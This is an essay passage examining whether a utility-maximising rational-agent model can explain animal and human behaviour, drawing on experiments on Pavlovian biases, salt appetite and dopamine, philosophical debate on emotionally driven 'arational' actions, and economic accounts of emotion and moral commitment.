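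The raccoons may simply have enjoyed rubbing coins, but an experiment with pigeons shows the conflict more clearly. Dayan and colleagues recount that in 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit up a key shortly before giving pigeons food, which arrived whatever the birds did. The pigeons started pecking the key anyway, and learned to do so faster than pigeons that got food only when they pecked. In 1969 Williams and Williams changed the rule so that any peck at the lit key cancelled the food on that trial, which meant a pigeon could get all the food by doing nothing. The birds pecked less than before, but they kept pecking and missed some of the food. Reward can't have taught them to do this, because food never followed a peck.

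Other animals make similar mistakes. Hershberger reported in 1986 that chicks could not learn to run away from food when running away was the only way to reach it. In a book published in 1925, Köhler described putting food behind a bent fence and letting dogs off the leash. Dogs that started far from the food ran around the fence and ate, but those that started close ran straight at the food and got stuck. The fence and the food were the same in both cases, so it is hard to explain the failure by what the dogs wanted.

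### A model of the conflict

Dayan and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of the pigeon's problem. The bird learns three quantities by trial and error: the food it gets on trials when it waits, q(wait), the food it gets when it pecks, q(peck), and the average food per trial, v. Since waiting always pays 1 and pecking pays 0, the first two settle at 1 and 0. The probability that the pigeon waits is

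p(wait) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q(wait) − q(peck)) − ωv]).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to one half. The number μ sets how strongly the bird favours the better-scoring act. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the share of control that goes to the inborn tendency to peck at things that predict food.

Suppose μ is 5. If ω is 0, the pigeon waits on σ(5), or 99%, of trials. For other values of ω, the result also depends on v, which settles at the share of trials on which the bird waits, because the bird is rewarded only on those trials. The pigeon waits on about 95% of trials if ω is 0.2, but on only about 38% if ω is 0.8. If ω is 2/3, it waits exactly half the time, whatever μ is, because the learned preference (1/3 × 1) and the urge to peck (2/3 × 1/2) cancel.

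A pigeon that holds back from pecking more often gets more food, but this makes the light a better sign of food, which strengthens the bird's urge to peck. This explains why the pigeon cannot completely train itself to stop pecking.

Dayan and colleagues chose the equation partly for simplicity and admit that they had little data on many of its details. The equation shows that this kind of competition would produce the pigeons' behavior, but not that pigeons' brains carry out this calculation.

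In the Dayan model, the pigeon's two controllers can work toward the same food, but the Pavlovian one has only a few rigid ways of getting it, mostly approach and withdrawal. The economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue had instead proposed that an emotional system with short-term goals competes with a deliberative system that also has long-term ones. If the sight of a cream bun triggers an approach in a person on her way to work, she may wrongly appear to value the present too highly. Dayan and colleagues suggest that willpower may partly consist of reducing ω. They don't claim that Pavlovian responses explain all short-sighted choices, since people also discount the future steeply in hypothetical problems, where there is nothing to approach.

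### Pressing a button when it costs money

Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, gave 47 adults a human version of the pigeon's problem. On each trial the participant saw one of four abstract pictures, and then a circle on one side of the screen. She could press a button to show which side it was on ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"). She had to find out by trial and error which response each picture called for:

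| | Chance to win £1 | Risk of losing £1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressing is correct** | Go to win | Go to avoid losing |
| **Doing nothing is correct** | No-go to win | No-go to avoid losing |

The correct response brought the better result 80% of the time, and the wrong one did so 20% of the time. Each picture appeared 60 times, for 240 trials in all.

Participants learned to press better when they could win money, and learned to hold back better when they could lose it. A person who cared only about money should learn to press for a reward as easily as to press to avoid a loss. The interaction was strong (F(1,45) = 40.15, p < 0.001), although people learned equally well from rewards and punishments overall. Only 26 of the 47 participants learned the whole task, defined as getting at least 80% correct for every picture in the second half of the experiment. In a later study that used painful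 shocks instead of losses, *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants were right on 81.1% of trials where they had to press to win and 65.1% of trials where they had to hold back to win.

Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared several models of how the participants learned. The best one gave each response a score:

score(go) = Q(go) + b + πV
score(no-go) = Q(no-go)

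Q is the learned value of the response, b is a constant tendency to press, and V is the average result the person has learned to expect from the picture. The term πV makes her more likely to press when she expects to win and less likely when she expects to lose. Someone who always holds back correctly on no-go-to-win trials wins 80% of the time, so V rises to 0.8 and increases the urge to press, as it did for the pigeons. Someone who always presses correctly to avoid losing still loses 20% of the time, so V stays at −0.2 and makes her hesitate. This model predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 participants better than chance. Models in which people were more sensitive to rewards than to punishments, or the reverse, did not explain the pattern as well.

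The reaction also depends on the kind of movement. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, asked 46 people to sort pictures of mushrooms by moving the cursor towards them, throwing them away or letting them go. The background showed patterns they had earlier seen paired with gains or losses of money. Patterns linked to gains made people more likely to approach a mushroom and less likely to get rid of one, and patterns linked to losses did the opposite. So a promising cue encourages approach specifically, rather than activity in general.

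Researchers are still working out how stable this bias is. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a game about repairing robots, which people played several times over a few weeks. In the first experiment, with 103 participants, the bias fell by half or more after the first session. One reason may be that each robot that needed a press had a counterpart that needed none, so players could work out answers by elimination. A second experiment, with 110 participants, used 24 robots in a less predictable order, and the bias persisted in every session, although it was largest in the first. People can apparently reduce the bias by reasoning when a task has a predictable pattern, but they remain prone to it when they have to learn each answer from experience.

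The bias is easy to reproduce on average, but people differ a lot. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (2026), participants pressed more for pictures that offered a win than for pictures that threatened a loss during a session with sham brain stimulation. *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* (2025) found that people pressed more for immediate rewards than for delayed ones, even when pressing was a mistake. This was the most common pattern, but a considerable number of participants showed no effect or the opposite one.

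The bias is a bigger problem for the rational-agent model if it affects what people do than if it affects what they learn. People who learn too little from trials on which they held back end up with false beliefs about the odds, but they can still choose whatever has the highest expected utility given those beliefs. The model has more trouble explaining people who have learned the odds correctly and press anyway. Earlier studies attributed at least part of the bias to learning, but in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026), the data favoured a bias in responding. That study used a different task from the one most of the earlier studies had used to separate the two explanations, so the disagreement remains open.

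### Rats that suddenly want salt

In the pigeons, an inborn response overrode the consequences of an act. An experiment with salt shows that a change in the body can make an animal want something it has only ever found disgusting.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with small tubes to deliver liquids directly into their mouths. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing. The liquid arrived whether or not the rats pressed a lever. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

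Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

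When the rats tasted the salt solution again later that day, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues about 40 times as much as before. Rats do this when they taste something pleasant. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

A learning system that only stores values from past experience cannot explain the sudden attraction. Such a system might update the value V of the lever after each taste by the rule

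V ← V + η(r − V),

where r is how good the taste was and η is the speed of learning. If the salt scores −1 every time, V settles near −1. The injection doesn't change V, because the rat has not tasted anything new. Even if salt now scored +1 and η were 0.2, V would go from −1 to −0.6, −0.28 and −0.02, and become positive only after the fourth taste. The rats needed no tastes at all.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered that the lever predicted a very salty taste, and that their brains recalculated its appeal from their current need. In a simplified version of their formula, a cue's attractiveness is its learned value plus log κ, where κ reflects the state of the body. Normally κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever's attractiveness equals its learned value of −1. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the lever's attractiveness rises to about 2. Since the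 sugar lever became no more attractive, κ must depend on which taste the cue predicts.

The change doesn't affect everything the rat has learned. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats had to taste salt again in their new state before they would perform actions that had previously produced it. So at the same moment, a rat can react to a cue as if salt were valuable but choose among learned actions as if it were worthless. A single utility function assigns salt only one value at a time, so it cannot describe both behaviors unless we say that the rat's actions rest on an outdated belief about how salt will taste.

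### Wanting without liking

The salt-deprived rats both wanted the salt and enjoyed it, but an animal can also enjoy food without wanting it. Many researchers had regarded dopamine, a brain chemical, as the source of pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless someone feeds them. Yet when Berridge and Robinson put sugar in the rats' mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of pleasure, and they reacted normally to bitter quinine. They could also learn to dislike a new taste.

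Berridge and Robinson use "liking" for the pleasure of getting something, which the rats kept, and "wanting" for the pull that makes an animal go after it, which the rats lost. They use quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. Wanting in this sense also differs from judging something good. A person can feel drawn to a cigarette that she expects to taste bad and thinks she would be better off without.

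Robinson and Berridge explain addiction differently from Stigler and Becker, who argue that the heroin user takes more because each dose produces less euphoria. Robinson and Berridge argue that drugs can make the brain's wanting system so sensitive that cues trigger intense craving, possibly even for a drug the person knows will be unpleasant. In that case the user isn't pursuing euphoria, even inefficiently, and we couldn't infer what she enjoys from a utility function fitted to her choices.

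### Letting utility depend on the body

Defenders of the model have a good reply to the salt experiment. Salt when the body lacks it and salt when the body has plenty are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities. Similarly, nobody thinks a person is irrational for wanting water when she is thirsty and refusing it when she isn't.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a precise theory. The body has a set point, or ideal level, for each of several quantities, such as temperature, glucose and salt. They define drive, D, as the distance between the body's current state and its set point:

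D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how sharply drive rises as the body moves away from the set point. The reward from eating or drinking something is the fall in drive it causes.

Take n = 4 and m = 2. If only salt is out of balance, drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose a rat can swallow 4 units of salt:

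| Salt level before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units too low | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 units too low | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| At the set point | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same salt is very rewarding in the first case and unpleasant in the last, so the rat's preferences seem to have reversed even though the formula has stayed the same.

The model also explains why a strong need can make meeting another need less rewarding. If the rat is 10 units short of both salt and food, its drive is √(10⁴ + 10⁴), or about 141. Swallowing 4 units of salt lowers this to √(6⁴ + 10⁴), or about 106, so the reward is about 35. If the rat were 10 units short of salt alone, the same dose would bring a reward of 64. The model predicts risk aversion too. For a rat short only of salt, an even chance of 8 units or nothing brings an average reward of 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 0 = 48, so the rat should take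 the certain 4 units.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal pursuing these rewards will also keep its body as close to the set point as it can, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be its drive at successive moments, and let each reward count γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. The total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

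The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the animal gets the most reward by minimizing its total future drive (the last bracket). One utility function can therefore cover hunger, thirst and cold, and it is highest when every need is met.

Even some automatic reactions fit this picture. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a cue before each injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, which kept their temperature near the set point as long as the alcohol came.

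People sometimes keep eating after they have had enough. To allow for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward from very tasty food. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point, T is 16 and a portion provides 4 units, a person already at her set point gets −16 + 16 = 0 from another portion, so she no longer has a reason to refuse it. They show that this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising her set point by T/(2 × 4) = 2 units, or as making her underestimate how full she is by 2 units. We can't tell from her eating alone whether she has a different goal or a mistaken belief, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

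### What bodily state can't explain

The set-point model accounts for the salt reversal if the rat remembers how much salt the lever predicts and compares that amount with its current need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the model to how dopamine responses to salt vary with the body's need for it. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards tied to a bodily regulatory system, so it leaves out novelty and the company of others. They also accept that a parent may sacrifice its own survival for its young.

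Hunger doesn't explain why a pigeon pecks when pecking cancels its food. A pigeon that is 10 units short of food gets a reward of 64 if it waits for a 4-unit meal, and nothing if it pecks. The meal is worth less to a less hungry pigeon, but until the bird is nearly full, waiting is still better than pecking. Making utility depend on bodily state can't explain the pecking, because the pigeon is in the same state whether it waits or pecks.

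A defender of the model can still say that the pigeon values pecking for its own sake, or that people enjoy pressing buttons. There is some evidence that people come to favour things they have acted on. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026), a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, found that participants later judged pictures that had called for a press to be better bets than pictures that had not, by more than the payoffs could explain. But a constant taste for pressing would make people press more whether they stood to win or to lose. To explain the bias, the pleasure of pressing would have to rise with the money a person expects to win, even when pressing will probably forfeit that money.

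People's behaviour once they know the rules also counts against this defence. In the experiment with £1 prizes, pressing the button on a no-go-to-win trial cut the chance of winning from 80% to 20%, at an average cost of 60p. Someone who pressed because she valued the enjoyment at more than 60p should keep pressing after the experimenter explains this. Guitart-Masip and colleagues report that people who receive careful instructions and plenty of practice choose correctly on more than 95% of trials, although the threat of a loss still slows their presses. So the people who pressed on no-go-to-win trials seem to have wanted the money and pressed by mistake.

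## The case that emotions move people without a goal

In a 1991 paper called "Arational Actions", the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people do some things intentionally, but not as a means to anything. For example, a woman might gouge the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates, knowing that it is only a photograph. Her action is harder to understand than that of people who press a button that costs them money, a mistake they rarely make once someone has explained the rules.

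### Hursthouse's argument

Hursthouse was attacking the idea that beliefs and desires can explain every intentional act. Philosophers often call this the Humean model, after David Hume. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) lists Hursthouse's counterexamples. Besides the photograph, these include rumpling someone's hair out of love, kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy, rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame.

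Hursthouse thought that most acts of these kinds meet three conditions. The person acts intentionally, unlike when she blushes or sweats. She doesn't act for a reason, in the sense of believing that the act will bring about something she wants. And she wouldn't have done it if she hadn't been feeling the emotion. Hursthouse called these acts arational, not irrational, because someone who ruffles a child's hair isn't usually going against anything she has reason to do.

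Hursthouse considered two purposes that might supply the missing reason. The first is to express the emotion. She accepted that the usual explanation works when a mother ruffles her son's hair to show that she loves him. But people who jump for joy don't usually have a separate wish to express their joy and then look for a way to do it. The second purpose is pleasure. A man who buries his face in his dead wife's clothes need not expect to enjoy it, and may find it agonising.

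Hursthouse's claim is fairly narrow. She thought belief-desire explanations work well for running from a bull in fear, or slapping someone to punish him. She also accepted that the woman with the photograph wants to gouge it, and denied only that the woman sees doing so as a means to something she values. The rational-agent model can accommodate this, since an outcome can include the act itself. So her examples are a bigger problem for the view that people always act for the sake of results than for the view that a utility function can fit people's choices.

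### Wanting to do exactly this

The philosopher Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked an obvious belief and desire. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes he can do so by moving as he is moving, so the act is both the means and the end.

This explains the role of belief in these acts, though it sounds like a trick. The widower has to know which clothes were his wife's. If he found out he was holding his sister's coat, he would presumably put it down and look for the right one. The woman with the photograph doesn't attack just any picture. Beliefs guide these acts in a way they don't guide a sneeze, and this is good evidence that the person wants to do something in particular.

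Smith's reply doesn't explain why anyone would want to roll in the clothes. He admitted that his account was "distinctly unsatisfying" until one mentions the grief, which by definition disposes a person to think, want and do all sorts of things. The philosophers Kovach and De Lancey answered that if grief already disposes the widower to roll in the clothes, the desire is superfluous. The reply also works equally well for any act, so it is open to the objection that a function that fits everything is uninformative.

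Some acts may also happen too fast for the rational-agent model to explain. Müller and Wong, in *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, report the objection that impulsive people often have no time to form a belief and a desire and put the two together. Pacherie (2002), in *Emotion and Action*, borrows John Searle's example of someone who is sitting and thinking about a philosophical problem and suddenly gets up and paces the room, without having formed an intention to pace beforehand. But this objection is weaker if desires don't have to be conscious or come before the act as separate events.

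Scarantino and Nielsen have a better objection. They imagine a man with a fetish for his dead wife's clothes who regularly rolls around in them without any grief. He has the same desire and belief as the widower, so these can't be what makes the widower's act one of grief. They also discuss a man so enraged at a dog for attacking his daughter that he keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead. If he had wanted to kill the dog, he should have stopped. Smith could say that the man wanted to keep shooting, but we would know about this desire only because he kept shooting.

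Smith therefore shows that Hursthouse hasn't found an intentional act with no desire behind it. But he gives no independent way to find out what the desire is or how much the person would give up to satisfy it, and a useful utility function needs both.

### Wishes and feelings

In 2000 the philosopher Peter Goldie tried to explain where these strange desires come from. He thought we can understand without further explanation why someone full of hatred would want to scratch out her rival's eyes, but not why she would want to scratch a photograph of her. In his view, "civilising constraints" stop her from attacking the rival. She therefore only wishes to hurt her, which for Goldie means that she wants to do it and imagines doing it, and she attacks the photograph as a symbol of the rival.

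But a person can imagine scratching out someone's eyes without touching a photograph, so the wish doesn't explain the act unless it also produces a desire of the kind Smith described. Goldie's account also leaves out acts with no symbolic target, such as kicking a table. He conceded that the explanation for these acts is probably closer to Hursthouse's, and that the person is simply in the grip of the emotion. Bennett (2021) adds in *The Problem of Expressive Action* that many everyday expressions of emotion aren't substitutes for anything forbidden. For example, someone who hugs a grieving friend isn't secretly wishing to do something else.

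Sabine Döring's 2003 account explains emotional action without a desire. She described an emotion as a conscious feeling that also evaluates something. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, which gives the person the goal of getting away from it. Grief presents a death as a loss, but gives no such goal because nothing the person does can undo the loss. When an emotion gives no goal, Döring thought, the feeling itself moves the person to act. She later argued in *Seeing What to Do* that emotions are a kind of perception with feeling, and so can also give people reasons.

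Scarantino and Nielsen object that many feelings don't move anyone to act. A person can feel the air from a ceiling fan in her hair and stay where she is. Unless Döring says what makes emotional feelings different, she has only replaced "he did it out of grief" with "he did it out of a feeling of grief".

### Goals that come with the emotion

Scarantino and Nielsen think that an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain kind of goal ahead of everything else. Fear is a tendency to avoid something, and anger is a tendency to remove an obstacle that the person blames. The tendency interrupts whatever the person was doing and persists through distractions. People don't choose the goal by deliberating, but they can often choose how to pursue it, or whether to pursue it at all. An employee whose boss has insulted her may think about her career before she answers back. People have less of this control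 as the emotion gets stronger.

They use this theory to divide Hursthouse's examples into acts that serve the emotion's goal and acts that people displace onto something else.

| Act | Type | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rumpling a lover's hair | Directly instrumental | It brings the lover closer |
| Jumping for joy | Instrumental through communication | It invites other people to join in |
| Gouging a photograph | Symbolically displaced | The photograph stands for the rival |
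| Rolling in a dead wife's clothes | Symbolically displaced | The clothes stand for the wife he can't be near |
| Kicking a door | Radically displaced | The target of the anger is out of reach |

The idea of displacement comes from the study of animals. A male stickleback that meets another male at the border of their territories is motivated both to attack and to flee, but digs instead. Kovach and De Lancey had earlier mentioned an angry lioness who attacks a tree trunk after her cub bites her. Scarantino and Nielsen argue that people do similar things when two motives conflict or when something blocks a motive. Someone upset by a phone call from her boss can't hit him, so she kicks the door.

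The comparison with animals is plausible, but it doesn't yet explain much, because biologists disagree about why displacement happens. Some have thought that blocked energy spills over into another behaviour, others that two conflicting motives suppress each other and release a third, and others that the conflict causes anxiety.

Müller and Wong accept many but not all of the goals in the table. Lovers often ruffle each other's hair when they are already in a close embrace, so the act can't bring them any closer. Jumping for joy may have evolved because it communicates something, but people who do it usually aren't trying to communicate.

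### Emotions that change the strength of desires

Brandon Yip defends the Humean model in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*. He argues that an emotion strengthens some desires and weakens others, and that the person then acts on her desires and beliefs in the usual way. In his example, a tiger escapes at a circus. Two men know from a documentary that they should avoid eye contact and move slowly. One, who has special-forces training, walks calmly to the exit. The other panics, stares at the tiger and runs.

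Both men want to be safe, so it seems that belief and desire can't explain the difference. Yip's answer is that fear greatly strengthens a simpler desire, to move away from the tiger. Suppose the nearest exit is right behind the tiger. Walking to it slowly gives a man a 90% chance of safety but takes him no further from the tiger, while running the other way gives him distance at once and a 30% chance of safety. The calm man gives distance a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 10:

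- Walking: 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Running: 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4

So he walks. If fear raises the weight of distance to 10 and leaves everything else the same, running scores 10 + 3 = 13 and walking still scores 9. The frightened man runs, although he wants safety just as much as before and knows the same facts. These made-up numbers illustrate how emotional behaviour can defeat the emotion's purpose and still maximise a utility function.

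Yip also responds to the charge that such desires are invented to fit the act. He thinks people learn some of them. A child who isn't allowed to hit anyone may come to attack pictures or toys when she is angry, until anger produces that desire directly. We could check this against her actual childhood, but if we know nothing about it, we could make up the history as easily as the desire.

The philosopher Isaac Wiegman objected that a desire should stop moving a person once she has satisfied it, but an angry person may carry on after tearing up the photograph, because it would take an apology to satisfy her anger. Yip replies that Wiegman confuses the anger with the desires it produces. A woman who has humiliated her rival can stop trying to humiliate her and still be angry.

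Yip accepts that his view depends on evidence about how people behave. He cites the psychologist Agnes Moors and her colleagues, who argue that much apparently automatic behaviour changes when experimenters change the value of its results or the chance of getting them. This supports his view, because a person who was merely reacting to a cue wouldn't respond to such changes. But the pigeons that went on pecking when it lost them food show that there are exceptions, and some acts of rage or panic may be among them.

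### Acts that fit the occasion

Others think that the acts Hursthouse describes are rational, but in a way that philosophers have overlooked. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, describes how he and his brothers decided to carry their grandfather's coffin instead of leaving it to the funeral director's staff. They knew that this was the custom and that their mother would want it. But Bennett thinks there was another reason, which was that carrying the coffin did justice to what their grandfather had meant to them. They weren't trying to bring about any further result.

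Bennett calls reasons of this kind expressive reasons. He thinks they apply even to terrible acts, such as Achilles dragging Hector's body around the walls of Troy after Hector killed Achilles' beloved Patroclus. We can say what Achilles saw in the act. He felt that Hector had defeated him irreversibly, and he refused to accept it, so he treated Hector as less than human. We can also criticize this as a bad way to grieve, which would make little sense if grief had taken hold of him like an uncontrollable impulse.

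Müller and Wong agree with Bennett about the coffin but not about the photograph. The woman who mutilates it seems to get real satisfaction from doing so, and the natural explanation is that she is symbolically attacking her rival, not giving form to her view of the situation. They also point out that jumping for joy is a way of doing justice to good news, but the person doesn't jump in order to do justice to it.

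Salomone-Sehr (2024), in *Emotions and (Allegedly) Arational Actions*, returns to a purpose that Hursthouse rejected. People often benefit from expressing their emotions, and Salomone-Sehr argues that someone can act for this reason with only an inkling of it. This makes it easier to believe that a person who gives in to tears is acting for a reason. But crying can also benefit someone who cries for no reason, so the benefit alone doesn't show why she cried. For the benefit to be her reason, her inkling of it has to help produce the crying, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

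A utility function can predict the brothers' choice if the outcome includes who carries the coffin, but it leaves out their reason for carrying it.

### Three ways to put emotion into the model

In "Emotions and Economic Theory" (1998), the social theorist Jon Elster argued that economists had mostly treated emotions as costs or benefits like any other, and he thought this was a mistake. On the economists' view, a woman who finds a wallet with $100 in it will return it if keeping the money would make her feel as bad as losing $150, because keeping it would leave her $50 worse off. But if guilt were only a cost, and a $20 pill could remove it, she should take the pill and keep the money, for a gain of $80. Elster thought that someone whom guilt deters from stealing would also feel guilty about taking the pill.

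This is a strong objection to the idea that she returns the wallet to avoid a bad feeling. It is a weaker objection to the rational-agent model, because her utility function can give a low value to keeping other people's money whether or not she would feel guilty. Her guilt then reflects her values, which a pill wouldn't change.

Another option is to say that an emotion temporarily changes the utility function, as in Yip's account of fear, much as salt becomes valuable to an animal that lacks it. But someone who drank water when she was thirsty doesn't regret it once her thirst has gone, while someone who smashed her husband's favourite vase in a rage may regret it an hour later. We can write one function for when she is enraged and another for when she is calm, but she may say that only the second represents what she wanted.

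The economist George Loewenstein proposed a third option in "Out of Control" (1996). He grouped strong emotions with hunger, pain and drug cravings as "visceral factors". At low levels, they change how much people want certain things, like a temporary change in the utility function. As they get stronger, they narrow people's attention to the present and to whatever would relieve the feeling, until people may knowingly act against their own interests. Loewenstein compared this to falling asleep at the wheel, which many drivers do without deciding to. He also thought that calm people underestimate how strongly such feelings will affect them. Elster similarly concluded that emotions change the rewards people face and also make people worse at choosing between those rewards.

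Varying the price of an act is one way to tell whether an emotion has changed a person's utility function or bypassed it. A furious man who will smash a $20 plate but not a $2,000 vase is still weighing consequences, but if he smashes whatever is nearest, he probably isn't. Hursthouse's examples suggest that people often weigh consequences, since the woman attacks a photograph and not her rival's eyes. The man who keeps shooting a dead dog better supports Loewenstein's view.

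### Sadness, disgust and a set of highlighters

Emotions can also affect choices unrelated to what caused them. *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) tested this with 199 people, most of them students, who thought they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, each person watched a film clip of about four minutes that showed the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Those who saw the sad or disgusting clip then wrote about how they would feel in that situation, and the others wrote about their daily activities.

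In the second study, half the participants already had a set of highlighter pens and made 28 choices between keeping it and trading it for cash, in amounts from $0.50 to $14. The other half only saw the set and made 28 choices between getting it and getting the same amounts of cash. Lerner and colleagues then picked one of each person's choices at random and carried it out, so it was in everyone's interest to answer honestly.

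After the neutral film, owners valued the set at $4.80 on average and non-owners at $3.70. People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the difference between them. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners' price, so sad people valued the set more when they didn't own it (t(67) = 3.67, p < 0.01).

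If sadness simply changed how much people liked highlighters, it should have moved owners' and non-owners' prices in the same direction. Both groups were choosing between ending up with the highlighters and ending up with cash. A utility function that counts only those two results can't explain why sad people valued the highlighters less when they owned them. Lerner and colleagues suggest that sadness gives people a goal of changing their circumstances, while disgust makes them want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new. A utility function that also counted change would fit the prices. But gaining or giving up highlighters can't undo a death in a film, and a participant might not stand by her price if she knew what had caused it.

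The original evidence for the rise in the non-owners' price was weak (p = 0.05), and each of the six groups had only about 33 people. Lerner and colleagues say that a second study of selling prices found the same pattern. *The Misery-Is-Not-Miserly Effect Revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) again found that sad people would pay more. Across the original and new studies, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. In the first experiment, where prices had a standard deviation of $2.20, that would be about 95 cents. Lerner worked on both papers, so the 2018 paper isn't an independent check.

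Masters and colleagues, in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (2024), found that emotions from an unrelated source also affected how much people would pay for lotteries, especially when they didn't know the probabilities. The effect was stronger with a realistic source that produced a mixture of emotions than with one designed to produce a single emotion. This makes it harder to measure a person's utilities, because the standard method relies on her choices between lotteries, and those choices may partly reflect unrelated emotions.

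### Anger and guilt as commitments

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that anger and guilt often serve people's interests because people don't calculate when they feel them.

In one of Robert Frank's examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. If he does, Jones can take him to court and get it back, but will lose $300 in earnings for the day. If Jones cared only about money, he would not go to court, and Smith, knowing this, would steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones will be furious and go to court whatever it costs, he will leave the briefcase alone. Suppose Jones's reputation for anger lowers the chance of a theft from 50% to 5%. His average loss is then 0.05 × $300 = $15, compared with 0.5 × $200 = $100 if he cared only about money.

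Guilt works in a similar way. A woman who would feel terrible about cheating her business partner won't cheat even when nobody could catch her, so people who recognise this will want to go into business with her. This helps her only if others can see what she is like. Frank thought that blushes, facial expressions and other signs of emotion are useful because they are hard to fake. If everyone could fake them, a cheat would get the same benefits.

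Jones gains from his temper only if he doesn't reconsider after the theft. By then it is too late to deter Smith, and going to court leaves Jones $100 worse off than giving up the briefcase. So he isn't going to court for the sake of deterrence, even if deterrence explains why people have tempers.

Frank's argument shows why people might do well by departing from self-interest, but it doesn't support the claim that they maximise a utility function. The model fits Jones if he values punishing Smith at more than $100. In that case he should go to court when it costs him $300 and give up when it costs him $30,000. If he would ruin himself over a briefcase, his anger is closer to what Loewenstein described. Frank's story works in both cases, because Smith is afraid to steal the briefcase as long as he expects Jones to go to court.

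## The case that moral reasons cannot be reduced to preferences

In Robert Frank's example, Jones goes to court because he is furious. But people also make sacrifices to do what they think is right when they feel little emotion, such as walking through the rain to vote in an election that one vote won't decide. Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists misunderstand such acts when they describe them with the same preferences as self-interested acts.

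Sen traced the problem to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth himself thought most people were "impure" egoists, and Sen wondered why anyone would build a theory on an assumption he thought was false. Later economists avoided the question by defining a person's utility from her choices, so that an egoist and a "raving altruist" both maximise their own utility as long as their choices are consistent. Sen objected that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them. He wrote that the "purely economic man", who uses a single preference ordering for all purposes, is "close to being a social moron".

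### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If the news of someone's torture makes a person sick, she feels sympathy. If it doesn't make her feel any worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is a case of commitment.

Sen thought acting on sympathy was in one sense egoistic, because a sympathetic person gains from other people's pleasure and suffers from their pain. But this doesn't mean she helps them in order to feel better. As Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, the good feeling may be a side effect of helping. Sympathy need not lead to action, since someone can be happy that a friend has recovered without having helped. Either way, the rational-agent model can easily include sympathy by making a person's utility rise when her friend gets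 better.

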